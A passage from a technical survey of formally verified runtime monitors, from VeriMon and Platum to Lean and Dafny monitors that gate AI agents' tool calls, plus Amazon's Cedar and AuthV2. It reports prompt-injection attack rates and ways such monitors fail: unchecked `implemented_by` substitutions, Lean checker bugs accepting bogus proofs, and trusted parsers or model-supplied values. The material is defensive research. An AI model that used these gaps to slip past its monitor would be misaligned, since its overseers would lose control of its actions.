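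One of their examples, read as a policy about payments, requires a receipt one or two days after every payment. Suppose someone makes payments D and E on day 1, a receipt for D arrives on day 2, and one for E arrives on day 5. Payment E breaks the rule. VeriMon reports this when it receives the events of day 5, which are the first sign that day 3 has passed. Until then it has to store every payment whose deadline is still open, and a monitor can easily get this bookkeeping wrong.

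By the theorem, VeriMon's output equals a mathematically defined set of results for any supported rule and any record of events so far. VeriMon reports only real violations, and it eventually reports every violation that the record is enough to establish. Supported rules must have bounded deadlines and finitely many answers at each moment. A request to list every name that has not made a payment, for instance, has infinitely many answers.

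The definitions and proofs took about 3,000 lines. Isabelle generated about 2,800 lines of OCaml from the algorithm. The team added 130 lines of unproved code and the parsers from MonPoly, an established monitor that has not been proved correct. The resulting monitor, VeriMon, handled about 4,000 events per second on one fairly complex rule, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly.

Schneider and colleagues then used VeriMon as a test oracle, treating its output as the correct answer. They generated random rules and event records and compared its output with that of two unproved monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu. Both of these gave answers that departed from the logic's standard meaning in unusual cases. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) describes these as "several errors". A later, faster version of VeriMon, presented in *A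 Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, exposed further, previously unknown bugs in MonPoly. The comparison with MonPoly can't reveal mistakes in the parsers, because VeriMon and MonPoly share them.

*Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules* (2022) extends the monitor and its proof to rules defined in terms of themselves. In *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2024), Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues verify a checker for the monitor's verdicts and leave the monitor unproved. Their tool, WhyMon, explains each verdict as a small proof, and the checker examines that proof, much as CompCert checks its register allocation.

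VeriMon detects violations but doesn't prevent them. A monitor that must allow or deny a payment immediately can't wait for that payment's receipt, so it needs a rule based on past events, such as one that refuses new payments while an earlier receipt is overdue.

### When a direct translation stands in for a proof

Drones and their ground stations often communicate through MAVLink, which defines the format of messages but doesn't enforce their order. To upload a flight plan, the ground station announces the number of waypoints, and the drone requests them one at a time. A fault in the ArduPilot flight software let a drone accept fewer waypoints than announced and fly a mixture of the old and new plans.

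Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors*, present Platum, which generates a C monitor to sit between the two. An engineer describes the permitted conversation in F\*, a language for programs and proofs, giving each message's sender, receiver, label, contents and conditions. Platum turns this into a graph of states and checks that:

- no state has two transitions with the same label;
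- every loop includes a message;
- every state except the last has a way out;
- every transition leads to a state that exists.

It then writes each state as a case in a C `switch` statement and each condition as an `if`.

The paper's subtitle calls the results "verified runtime checkers", and its text describes the generated checks as faithful implementations. Some parts of that description are better supported than others.

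| Part | Support |
|---|---|
| MAVLink's message definitions become F\* types | A Python script, with no proof described |
| The four checks always finish | Checked by F\* |
| The label check detects duplicates | Proved with the solver Z3 |
| The other three checks establish their properties | Stated, with no proof described |
| The C code has the same meaning as the F\* conditions and states | Argued from the direct translation |
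| The monitor accepts only permitted conversations | "Deferred to future work" |

The last of these, the refinement theorem, is missing. The experiments don't make up for that, because they measured only time and memory. Platum added 4.22 microseconds per message to a simple relay, compared with 27.14 for an earlier OCaml version.

The spending example shows a weakness in the argument from directness. Platum translates conditions symbol by symbol and maps F\*'s basic types to C types such as 32-bit integers. But F\*'s `int` has no upper limit, so a sum that is correct in F\* can overflow in C. The flight-plan monitor avoids overflow because the number of waypoints is small, but a monitor for another policy might not.

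Amorim and colleagues also claim more than the structural checks establish. They say that the monitor can't get stuck, but the third check only counts the transitions out of each state. A state whose only exit requires a number to be both above 5 and below 5 would pass. The paper's mathematical version of the upload protocol has a similar error. It keeps the waypoint counter below the announced total but accepts a successful finish only when the counter equals the total, so no upload could succeed. The F\* version lets the counter reach the total. The two versions have the same graph, so the four checks give the same results for both.

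To save time, the code first consults a lookup table that lets messages someone has classed as harmless skip the state machine. Wrongly classing a message as harmless would break complete mediation. The C excerpt in the paper checks a message's type and waypoint count but not its sender, so the surrounding software must establish who sent it.

Amorim and colleagues decided against Low\*, an established route from F\* to verified C, because their monitors use no dynamic memory and so don't need its proofs about memory. That is a reasonable argument about memory safety, but it doesn't show that the translation to C preserves the conditions' meaning. Copilot also translates directly to C, and its verifier still found an incorrect sign function and an out-of-bounds access. A similar verifier seems feasible for Platum, whose monitors also use fixed memory and handle each message with one call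 to a step function.

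## Running the proven policy itself in front of an AI agent

Copilot and Platum translate a policy into C, and someone then has to show that the C does what the policy says. A monitor can avoid that step by running the policy model itself. An engineer writes the policy in a language for both programs and proofs, proves theorems about the definitions, then compiles and runs those same definitions. In Lean, the spending rule and its theorem look like this:

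```
def allow (s a : Nat) : Bool := a > 0 && s + a ≤ 100

theorem within_limit (s a : Nat) (h : allow s a = true) :
    s + a ≤ 100 := by
  simp [allow] at h; omega
```

The control layer calls `allow` before each payment. Lean's natural numbers (`Nat`) have no upper limit, so 60 + 200 is 260 and the monitor denies the request.

Haskell was ruled out for seL4 because of the supporting code it needs, but that code matters much less here because a monitor for an AI agent runs on an ordinary computer and makes one decision per tool call.

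### What a compiled Lean program still trusts

The theorem is about the logical definition of `allow`, but the processor runs a compiled version. Lean 4's compiler, described by de Moura and Ullrich, produces C code, which an ordinary C compiler turns into a binary. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, anyone who runs the binary trusts both compilers and every place where other code replaces a logical definition.

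Such replacements are routine. Lean defines addition in a way that suits proofs but would be far too slow to run. As Jam (2021), in *Bypass lean functions with lean functions at runtime?*, explains, an attribute called `extern` makes the compiled program call fast foreign code instead. A second attribute, `implemented_by`, substitutes another Lean function. According to Lean's documentation, nothing checks that the two functions are equivalent. An engineer could therefore bring back the 8-bit fault without disturbing any theorem:

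```
def add8 (s a : Nat) : Nat := (s + a) % 256

@[implemented_by add8]
def total (s a : Nat) : Nat := s + a
```

If `allow` used `total s a` in place of `s + a`, Lean would still accept the theorem about the limit, because `total` is logically ordinary addition. But the compiled monitor would run `add8` and allow a request for 200 after 60 had been spent.

Lean has a safer attribute, `csimp`, which requires a proof that the two functions are equal and so would never accept `add8`. According to Lean's documentation, a `csimp` replacement affects only code compiled after it. Code compiled earlier may keep running the slower definition, which is harmless because the results are the same.

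Some users distrust unproved replacements. Lean's `native_decide` proof command settles a statement by compiling and running it, so a wrong replacement can make the command accept a false theorem. Meiburg (2025) mentions mathematicians who reject proofs that use `native_decide`, and understands `implemented_by` to be the reason. A running monitor also always depends on compiled code, so its reviewers should search the source for both `extern` and `implemented_by`.

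The parser also remains part of the code that must be trusted. Tool calls usually arrive as text, and if the parser reads a request to spend 200 as 20, the proven rule will correctly allow 20, but the agent will spend 200.

Lean's runtime, the supporting code linked into every compiled program, also lies outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the zlib compression library, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) gives a total of 105 million runs, which found no memory faults in the library but found a way to make some unverified archive code stop responding. Both faults were in code the proof didn't cover, as with seL4 and CompCert.

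Lean's proof checker has had faults too. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one, fixed on 22 July, that let a malicious program running alongside the checker get any theorem accepted. Lean (2026) fixed another six days later, which also affected comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have that fault but had recently had a different one. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another fault in Lean, which made a short bogus proof appear checked. An engineer who writes an honest proof is unlikely to trigger such a fault. The risk is greater if an untrusted person or AI agent wrote the proof, so it makes sense to recheck those proofs with a corrected version of Lean and a second checker.

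### Rules about what has happened so far

LeanGuard, the monitor built by Sankar and colleagues, runs compiled Lean policies that can refer to earlier events. A policy contains three kinds of rules. A permit authorizes a class of tool calls, and LeanGuard denies any call that no permit covers. A requirement adds a condition, such as that the customer owns the order. A forbid blocks a call outright. LeanGuard allows a call exactly when

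(some permit holds) and (every applicable requirement holds) and (no applicable forbid holds) and (no error occurs).

A broad permit therefore can't override a forbid or an unmet requirement. The last condition prevents a "not" or an "or" from turning missing data into permission.

Three operators let a rule refer to the history. PREVIOUS means that a condition held at the preceding relevant event, ONCE means that it held at some earlier point, and SINCE means that it has held continuously since some event. An engineer can limit each operator to a time window or to events about one customer or order. For example, a rule might let an agent cancel an order only if the agent has already looked up that order.

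Running the proven definitions doesn't protect against a mistake in them. If the code for SINCE skipped an event, the model and the monitor would both contain the error. Sankar and colleagues therefore define the policy language's meaning a second time, using LeanLTL, a Lean library for temporal logic. LeanLTL's operators, such as "eventually" and "until", refer to later points in time, so the researchers list the history from newest event to oldest. Moving forward along the list then means going back in time, so ONCE becomes "eventually" and SINCE becomes "until". Suppose an agent looks up an order and the customer then confirms a change. The list is [confirmation, lookup], and "eventually lookup" is true because the lookup comes second.

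Their equivalence proof compares the running evaluator with this second meaning, first for single formulas, then for combinations of rules, and finally for the complete decision with its error condition. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so no proving happens during a tool call. A script also rejects any theorem that depends on a missing proof or a nonstandard axiom. It would not detect a bad `implemented_by`, because the theorem about the logical definition would still be true. The guarantee also depends on the Lean compiler, which Sankar and colleagues don't mention among their limitations.

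### What enforcement costs in completed tasks

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 tasks under policies totalling 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean. When a call was denied, the agent in one arm was told only that the call had not run, while the agent in another was also given the violated rule and a hint.

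| | No monitor | LeanGuard, bare denial | LeanGuard, rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which a forbidden call took effect | at least 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Episodes a language-model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the same rules decide which calls run and which calls count as forbidden. The drop in completed tasks is more informative. Across all tasks, it is statistically significant when the agent receives only a denial, but not when it also receives the rule and a hint. Even with hints, though, completion of the shop tasks fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. In a separate run with one model and four attempts per task, it fell by 11.9 percentage points. Part of the loss may come from the policy itself. One rule lets an agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy,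 and it stopped 158 calls.

The other benchmark, DTap, measures the success rate of prompt injection, which is text written to turn an agent against its instructions. The text can appear in the user's request (a direct attack) or in material the agent reads (an indirect attack).

| | No monitor | LeanGuard, rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
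| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Most legitimate tasks failed because the agents had authority to read data but not to change it. In travel, finance and law, the agents completed no legitimate tasks, so the low attack rates in those areas are partly due to how little the agents could do. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because few of them require changes. In telecom, the direct attack rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while task completion stayed at about 75%.

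Lean can also search for an acceptable alternative to a denied call. If an agent has spent 60 of its 100 units and asks for 70 more, the search can propose 40 and prove that the policy allows it. Wrong argument values caused 252 of the recorded denials, and the search found a proven alternative for 88 of them, taking a median of 2 milliseconds. LeanGuard doesn't yet run this search while an agent is working.

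### Permissions that run out

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, divide the monitor between two programs. A Lean process holds the security state, and Python carries out the calls. One of their examples lets an agent send the public fields of a private report to Alice once. Each call goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a call using handles, which are names for stored values. Python passes the call to Lean.
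2. Lean looks up the actual values. It checks how confidential they are, which tool produced the text, whether the address came from the designated directory, and whether any sends remain.
3. If everything passes, Lean uses up the permission, and only then does Python call the mail tool.
4. Python reports the result to Lean, which records the new value, its confidentiality and the values it came from.

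The agent can't describe one value to the monitor and send another, because Lean retrieves the values itself. A failed send still uses up the permission, since the message may have gone out despite the error. Every action also needs permission from two lists, one for the user and one for the application.

Permissions that run out make a policy hard to change. Suppose the list contains "delete B once", then "delete A once", and Lean uses up the first entry that matches each action. An agent can delete A and then B. If the first entry is widened to "delete A or B once", deleting A uses up that entry, so the agent can no longer complete the legitimate task of deleting A and then B. It can also delete A twice, which the original list forbade.

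Agenra checks such changes with a forward simulation between the old and new records of use. Whenever a call can use a permission under the old policy, some permission must be available for it under the new one, and the two records must stay related afterwards. Of 51 changes that the researchers wrote, the checks approved all 21 harmless ones and none of the 30 that broke a task. The checks do not test whether a change is safe. For example, a change that allows two sends to Alice instead of one passes because every old task still works, even though the agent can now send the report twice.

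Some of Agenra's theorems are about the Lean functions that run, while others are about separate models. For instance, one of its analysis tools translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, and the complete proof for that translation is on paper. Agenra also trusts Python to translate the policy, pass messages and make exactly the call that Lean approved. The Lean theorems would all still be true if Python sent a different message.

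In small trials with live agents, a fixed set of attacks led one unguarded model to make unauthorized sends in 15 of 20 runs and another in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both to zero, but so did a guard that the researchers wrote by hand without proofs. The trials therefore give no evidence that the proved monitor works better than a carefully written ordinary one, and any advantage would have to come from untested cases. The slowdown was small. A task with three to five calls took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds, at most about twice as long as with a Python version of the monitor.

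### A proof over every action a model could return

An agent's language model may behave in ways its developers never saw in testing. Moon and Varshney's Dafny proof about the PocketFlow framework therefore assumes almost nothing about the model. They declare it as an external method that has no body and returns a value of type `Action`. The proof can rely only on that type, so it must show that the framework behaves safely for every possible `Action`. The result doesn't depend on how the model was trained or how capable it is.

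The PocketFlow policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, use only listed tools, and take only a limited number of steps. A forward simulation matches each step of a detailed model of the framework to a step of an abstract specification that has the same action and a related outside event. Separate contracts connect the executable Dafny code to the detailed model. Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

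A narrower type gives a stronger guarantee. If one variant meant "run this shell command" and the policy only checked whether the agent was allowed to use the shell, the proof would cover every command but guarantee nothing about what the command did.

Dafny's compiler then turns the verified code into Python, and no proof covers that translation. Moon and Varshney list the Dafny verifier and compiler among the trusted parts. When they ran the compiled program on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. The 8-bit fault is unlikely to appear here because integers have no upper limit in either language, but testing is the only direct evidence for the translation. The verified compiler from Dafny to CakeML could close this gap for programs in the part of Dafny it supports. The code that converts the model's raw output into an `Action` would still be trusted.

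### Labels that follow the data

Agents that write software often run shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a sandbox and infers a list of simpler actions, such as "copy" and "upload", from the command's behavior. A policy core written in Lean then decides whether the command's effects may become permanent. The core's theorems take the inferred list as given, so they don't cover the inference step.

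The core keeps a label for each file, with Public below Internal, Internal below Sensitive, and Sensitive below Secret. It also keeps a label for what the agent has seen. Write σ(*f*) for the label of file *f*, *T* for the agent's label, and ⊔ for the higher of two labels. Then:

- reading *f* changes *T* to *T* ⊔ σ(*f*);
- writing to *f* changes σ(*f*) to σ(*f*) ⊔ *T*;
- copying *f* to *g* changes σ(*g*) to σ(*f*) ⊔ the location label of *g*'s folder.

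Suppose a rule allows uploads only if *T* ⊔ σ(*f*) is Public. An agent that has seen only Public data may upload a Public report. If it then copies a Sensitive inventory into the report, the report becomes Sensitive, and the core denies the same upload command. Copying doesn't change *T*, because the agent never saw the contents. One rule can therefore cover data that has been copied any number of times.

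A policy can `require` other policies, for instance one that applies across a whole company. Tether's decision is

(the local rules allow the action) and (every required policy allows it).

If a required policy denies an action, the whole condition is false, regardless of the local rules. Another clause, `grant`, can allow more actions, but only where no local rule applies, and it can't affect a required policy. Sistla and colleagues prove this in Lean for every policy and every system of labels. They also prove that adding rules can't cancel a local denial, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. So a project team can add its own rules without accidentally weakening the company's, though the theorems don't show that the company's policy forbids the right things.

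Sistla and colleagues prove seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their experiments. One is that Secret data never reaches an agent that starts with no Secret data. The definition of "reaches" follows data from action to action without using the labels, so the proof would fail if the labels failed to track a copy. This definition serves the same purpose as LeanGuard's second meaning. The proofs, written with help from a language model, hold for action sequences of any length.

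The prototype runs the Lean policy directly, though its developers suggest pairing the policy with a faster Rust version and testing that the two agree. They compared the prototype with Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Claude Code, on two sets of recorded runs by coding agents.

| | Harmful runs stopped, of 344 | Harmless runs stopped, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
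| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The comparison favours Tether. It leaves out runs with actions Tether can't model, such as database queries. Sistla and colleagues also refined the shared rules by trying them on benchmark runs, so Tether might do worse on new tasks.

### Harmful answers and missing rules

None of these monitors can stop harm in what an agent writes to its user. On DTap, attacks that the benchmark judged only by the text of the answer succeeded 41.0% of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it. In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, it approved no call that changed data. Tether has a similar limit, since a policy about files and networks can't be used to judge whether an edit to a permitted file is good. In the two sets of runs used to test Tether, 28.2% and 22.1% depended on such questions of content. A person or another model has to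 judge the meaning in these cases.

A proven policy can also be missing rules. Sankar and colleagues audited the 88 LeanGuard episodes that the language-model judge had flagged in the arm with hints. Some of the flags were mistaken, but others concerned real instructions that nobody had put into Lean, such as a limit on the total extra data a customer may receive. In a few cases, a separate model had recorded customers' confirmations incorrectly, so LeanGuard enforced the rules using false information.

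Agenra's original policy for the report let the agent send Alice any Public text, whether or not it came from the tool that prepares the report. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls captured from their trials, the proved monitor would have allowed five that the unproved, hand-written guard rejected. They added a rule that checks which tool produced the text, and it rejects all five calls. The tool could still have been given something other than the report, and preventing that takes one more rule.

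Automatic checks on specifications can miss such omissions. Moon and Varshney deliberately damaged each proof and required Dafny to reject it, because a rejection shows that the specification requires something. The specification with the permanently empty field passed this test and their other checks, because the damage affected a different part of the proof.

All four systems also assume that the policy matches what its owner intended and that every action passes through the monitor. The table doesn't list these assumptions.

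| System | Main theorems | Code that runs | Trusted parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | The complete decision agrees with a separate temporal-logic meaning, for every policy and history | Compiled Lean | Lean's checker, compiler and runtime; the adapter; records of customers' confirmations |
| Agenra | Allowed calls stay within both permission lists; approved policy changes keep old tasks working | Compiled Lean for decisions, Python for tool calls | Lean's checker, compiler and runtime; Python's translation and calls; descriptions of what each tool does |
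| Containment Verification | The framework emits only permitted events, for every `Action` | Python compiled from Dafny | Dafny's verifier and compiler; conversion of model output into an `Action`; the Python runtime |
| Tether | Nothing overrides a required policy; seven properties of the 24-rule policy | Lean policy core, fed by a sandbox | Lean's checker, compiler and runtime; the operating system; the sandbox and its inference of actions |

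## Testing production code against an executable model

Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for authorization policies, already pairs Lean with Rust in the way Tether's developers suggest. Its engineers prove theorems about a Lean model, write the production engine separately in Rust, and run both on the same generated inputs. The model serves as the test oracle, as VeriMon did for two other monitors, so nobody has to work out the expected result of each test by hand.

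Tests check only the inputs that someone tried, so a team needs a reason to choose them over a proof. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains why the Cedar team rejected two ways of getting a proof. The first was to write the whole product in Lean and deploy the C code that Lean's compiler generates. But few programmers know Lean, it lacks many libraries, and debugging a failure could mean stepping through generated C. The second was to prove the Rust code correct directly, with tools such as Aeneas. In 2024 these tools handled only some styles of Rust and little of its standard library, so the team would probably have had to rewrite code to suit the tools at every release.

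Microsoft's proofs about SymCrypt suggest that the second objection is weaker now, but *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) describes Cedar as still relying on tests to check that the engine matches the model.

### Cedar's model and its engine

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids an action. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. The spending limit could look like this:

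```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 0 &&
       context.spent + context.amount <= 100 };
```

If a policy produces an error, Cedar ignores that policy, whereas LeanGuard would deny the request. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) lists arithmetic overflow among the possible errors. If the sum above overflows, Cedar ignores the permit and denies the payment. If the limit were instead written as a forbid policy for totals above 100, next to a broad permit, Cedar would ignore the forbid and allow the payment. It is therefore safer to put a limit in the permit. Cedar's validator checks policies against a schema, which describes the data, and rules out type errors such as using a missing attribute, but it does not rule out overflow.

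The Lean model is about a tenth the size of the production code:

| Component | Lean model, lines | Lean proofs, lines | Rust production code, lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | none |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* gives higher figures for the Rust code because it includes tests.

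The theorems establish that a forbid always overrides a permit, that Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, that the order of policies doesn't matter, and that every function finishes. The largest proof, which took 18 person-days, shows that a policy accepted by the validator never causes a type error. All of these theorems are about the Lean code, and the evidence that they also hold for the Rust code is that it gives the same answers as the Lean code in tests.

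### Generating tests that reach the logic

Each differential test needs a policy, some data and a request. Generating the three independently works badly because a random policy might test whether `resource.colour` is "red" when nothing in the data has a colour. The model and the production code would then both hit an error, ignore the policy and deny the request, so their results would match without either having compared any colours.

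Cedar's main generator therefore starts with a schema, such as one in which every list has an owner. It then creates data that fits the schema, such as a list owned by Alice, and finally a policy and a request that refer to that data. If the policy permits owners to read their lists and Alice asks to read hers, both programs must look up the list's owner and compare that owner with Alice.

Well-formed policies never exercise the code that handles errors, so a second generator also produces conditions with type errors. It did not replace the first generator, which still produced more complicated policies and found faults faster. The engineers had hoped the second could replace it, because their testing tool favours inputs that reach code not yet run. A third generator creates several policies without conditions, to test how the authorizer combines them.

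Even when the tests ran every line of the code, many of them were trivial. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from the main generator were just "true" or "false". With a new generator for expressions of all types, this fell to 9.7% of Boolean expressions.

In 2024 each kind of test ran for six hours a day on four virtual processors, usually enough for millions of inputs. The median test took 6 microseconds in Lean and 10 in Rust, so the model didn't slow the testing down. Pant reports that Cedar was running about 100 million differential tests a night by 2026. The engineers also keep a small set of useful inputs and rerun them whenever they change the code. These reruns have caught faults in new features before the nightly run.

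Under Cedar's release rule, a new version can't be released until its model, proofs and differential tests are up to date. Pant says nothing ships until the model and the code agree, though the tests only check agreement on the inputs tested.

### What proof and testing each found

Work on the proofs exposed four faults, all in the validator. One could make the validator run forever on certain inputs. Lean accepts a function only with a proof that it finishes, and the engineers found the fault while writing that proof. Random testing had missed it because the inputs that trigger it are extremely unlikely. The engineers found the other three while working on the proof about type errors.

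Testing exposed 21 more:

| Test | What it checks | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizer parity | Rust and Lean make the same decision | 6 |
| Validator parity | Rust and Lean accept the same policies | 4 |
| Parser round trip | Printing a policy and reading it back leaves it unchanged | 6 |
| Formatter round trip | The same, with automatic formatting in between | 2 |
| Validation soundness | Accepted policies cause no type errors when run | 3 |

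Comparing the engine with the model found only the 10 faults in the first two rows. Property-based testing, which checks a general rule on random inputs and needs no model, found the other 11. The parser has no Lean version, so of the two methods, only property-based testing could be used on it.

Shah (2024), in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, attributes the discovery of 25 faults to differential testing and 4 to failed proofs. Disselkoen and colleagues count 21 for differential testing, which is the better figure because they describe each fault individually. Shah's 25 equals 21 plus 4, so it may be the total for both methods.

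These numbers aren't evidence that testing works better than proof, because the proofs concerned 1,673 lines of model, while the tests covered a much larger program, including parts with no model.

When the two programs disagree, someone has to decide which is wrong. In one case, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the model didn't. In another, the model rejected a valid address. In a third, the programs disagreed about the length of a string, and neither was clearly wrong, because length can be counted in bytes, Unicode code points or visible characters. The letter "é", for example, is one visible character but takes at least two bytes in the UTF-8 encoding. The engineers dropped the string-length feature because they decided it would confuse users.

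### Faults that appeared after release

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine faults that their tests missed. They fixed four of these after publishing Cedar's code. The parser accepted some malformed policies, one function could crash, another couldn't convert certain policies to a different format, and the validator mishandled policies made from templates. Broader tests could have caught all four, but the tests at the time didn't systematically try malformed policies or call the functions involved.

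Later faults in the engine include one in parsing small negative decimals. Cedar's developers fixed it in versions 4.5.2, 4.6.2, 4.7.1 and 4.8.1, according to the release notes reproduced in GitHub's *Update Rust crate cedar-policy-core to v4.10.0* (2025). Differential tests could have caught this fault if they had generated such numbers and the model had parsed them correctly. Version 4.8.0 made the validator slightly more permissive to match the Lean model. Earlier releases must therefore have rejected some policies that the model accepts, despite the release rule, but this is safer than accepting policies that the model rejects.

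Several security advisories in 2026 concerned the code around the engine. CedarJava lets Java programs send requests to the Rust engine. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) describes a fault in CedarJava's data encoding that could make the engine treat an ordinary record as a reference to a user or resource. The advisory rates the fault's severity at 8.8 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) reports that poor input handling in CedarJava could allow policy injection, in which text meant as data becomes part of a policy. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-55771* describes a third fault, which made CedarJava compare identifiers incorrectly. This didn't affect the engine's decisions but could cause errors in programs that made their own comparisons.

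Cedar's add-on for the web framework Express had a different problem. It used a request's full address to choose which action to check, while Express used only part of the address to choose which code to run. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cedar-Policy/Authorization-for-Expressjs package* (2026) classes this as an authorization bypass. Tests that compare the Rust engine with the Lean model could not have caught any of these four faults, because those tests don't run the Java library or the web add-on.

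Cedar also has a separate implementation in Go. Aikido (2026) reports that the Go code applied time-zone offsets in the wrong direction, which could change decisions that depend on the time. Cedar's model covers dates and times, so testing the Go code against the model could have exposed the error. The Go code also misread some records as references and dropped their other fields, a fault that Aikido published in April. Finding that fault would have required tests that sent data through the Go parser. An organization that uses Cedar should check which implementation it runs, because Amazon's nightly tests are evidence only about the Rust engine.

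### Policy analysis, and Cedar in front of AI agents

Cedar's engineers have used the same method for tools that analyse policies. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* illustrates why such tools are useful with a policy that permits bulk discounts unless the product is a limited edition. Someone changes the exception to "unless the product is a limited edition and the order is for more than 200 items". The policy is longer and looks stricter, but it now permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items. An analysis tool can find this by translating both versions into formulas and using an SMT solver to search for a request on which the two versions differ.

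SymCert, Torlak's framework in Lean, provides components for building these tools that are already proved correct. Modelling five analyses with it and proving them correct took one working day, although building the framework took about 660 hours. The proofs assume that the SMT solver is correct. Developers then rewrote the framework and the analyses in Rust for a service that now runs in production, and they test the Rust code daily against the Lean version.

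Cedar also controls AI agents' tool calls in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the feature's full release in March. A gateway between the agent and its tools uses the Cedar engine to allow or block each call. Once a customer attaches a set of policies, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. Customers can describe a rule in ordinary language, and a language model translates it into Cedar. The service then checks the result for mistakes, such as conditions that can never be true.

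The gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it, so complete mediation depends on how the customer sets up the agent. Some facts in a request are also less reliable than others. In one of AWS's examples, a discount requires a platinum customer and an order of at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the language model can't alter, but the quantity comes from the model's own tool call. Cedar will reject a quantity of 49, but it can't detect the error if the model writes 50 for an order of 10.

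### AuthV2: replacing an engine without changing its answers

When Cedar's two programs disagreed, its engineers could change either program or the language itself. The team that replaced the engine behind Amazon's own cloud authorization had much less freedom, because that engine had been in use for about ten years and a change in its decisions could deny customers access or grant it to unauthorized people. The engine controls access to more than 200 services and handles about a billion requests a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, calls the old engine AuthV1 and its replacement AuthV2.

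AuthV1 is a Java program that uses features that Java proof tools handled poorly, so the team wrote a new engine in Dafny and generated Java from it. The project took four years, divided evenly between the specification, code and proofs, the compiler, and testing.

| Part of AuthV2 | Lines |
|---|---|
| Dafny specification and proofs | 11,570 |
| Dafny descriptions of Java's libraries | 1,557 |
| Dafny implementation | 2,751 |
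| Generated Java | 3,303 |

The specification defines the right answers as simply as possible, and the implementation computes the same answers quickly. One example is matching a file name against a pattern such as `photo-*.jpg`. In the specification, a star either matches nothing or matches one more character, and the function tries both possibilities at every step. This is easy to understand, but the running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text. The implementation uses loops and takes quadratic time at worst. Dafny checks that the two agree for every pattern and text. Of the implementation's 220 lines for this task, 111 exist only for the proof.

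The team also proved 52 lemmas about the specification, for example that a policy denying a request overrides any policy allowing it. The descriptions of Java's libraries are unproven, so if one were wrong, the theorem could hold for the Dafny code but not for the Java code.

None of this shows that the specification matches AuthV1, which can only be checked against AuthV1 itself. The team wrote an early version of the specification in Scala, a language that works with Java, and compared it with AuthV1 on generated inputs. The generators had to create requests and policies likely to match each other, because AuthV1 would immediately deny almost any random request. The tests had exposed 13 differences after about three person-months of work.

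Keeping the proofs working was a large part of the job. Most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, even when the change seemed unrelated, and this delayed deployments by up to 14 days. The team made the proofs more explicit so they relied less on the solver's automatic search. The proofs in the text-handling module grew from 300 lines to 1,100, and the number of unstable proof goals across the project fell from 41 to 4.

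### From proved Dafny to readable Java

Dafny already had a compiler to Java, but its output was slow and hard to read. The people who operated AuthV1 were not Dafny experts, and they wanted to review the new engine before trusting it. Chakarov and colleagues therefore wrote a compiler for DafnyLite, a subset of Dafny that leaves out features with no simple equivalent in Java. The compiler deletes code that exists only for proofs and translates the rest almost line by line. It works in thirty small passes, most of them simple clean-ups such as merging variables or removing nested blocks.

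No proof covers this compiler. The team tested it by generating random programs and comparing its output with that of Dafny's standard compilers, which exposed several faults. They also run a tool called the Checker Framework on the Java code. Chakarov and colleagues call this translation validation, but it is much weaker than the checks on seL4's binary. It confirms four properties, including that the code never follows a null pointer and has no unintended side effects. Code with all four properties could still give a wrong answer. The proof therefore covers only the Dafny code, and the evidence for the Java consists of these checks, human review and tests.

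### Shadow testing on live requests

Throughout 2023 the team ran AuthV2 as a shadow. Both engines received the same live requests, but only AuthV1's answers took effect, and the software reported any difference. The team began with 0.1% of requests and increased the share to 100% as mismatches became rarer, going through eight versions of AuthV2.

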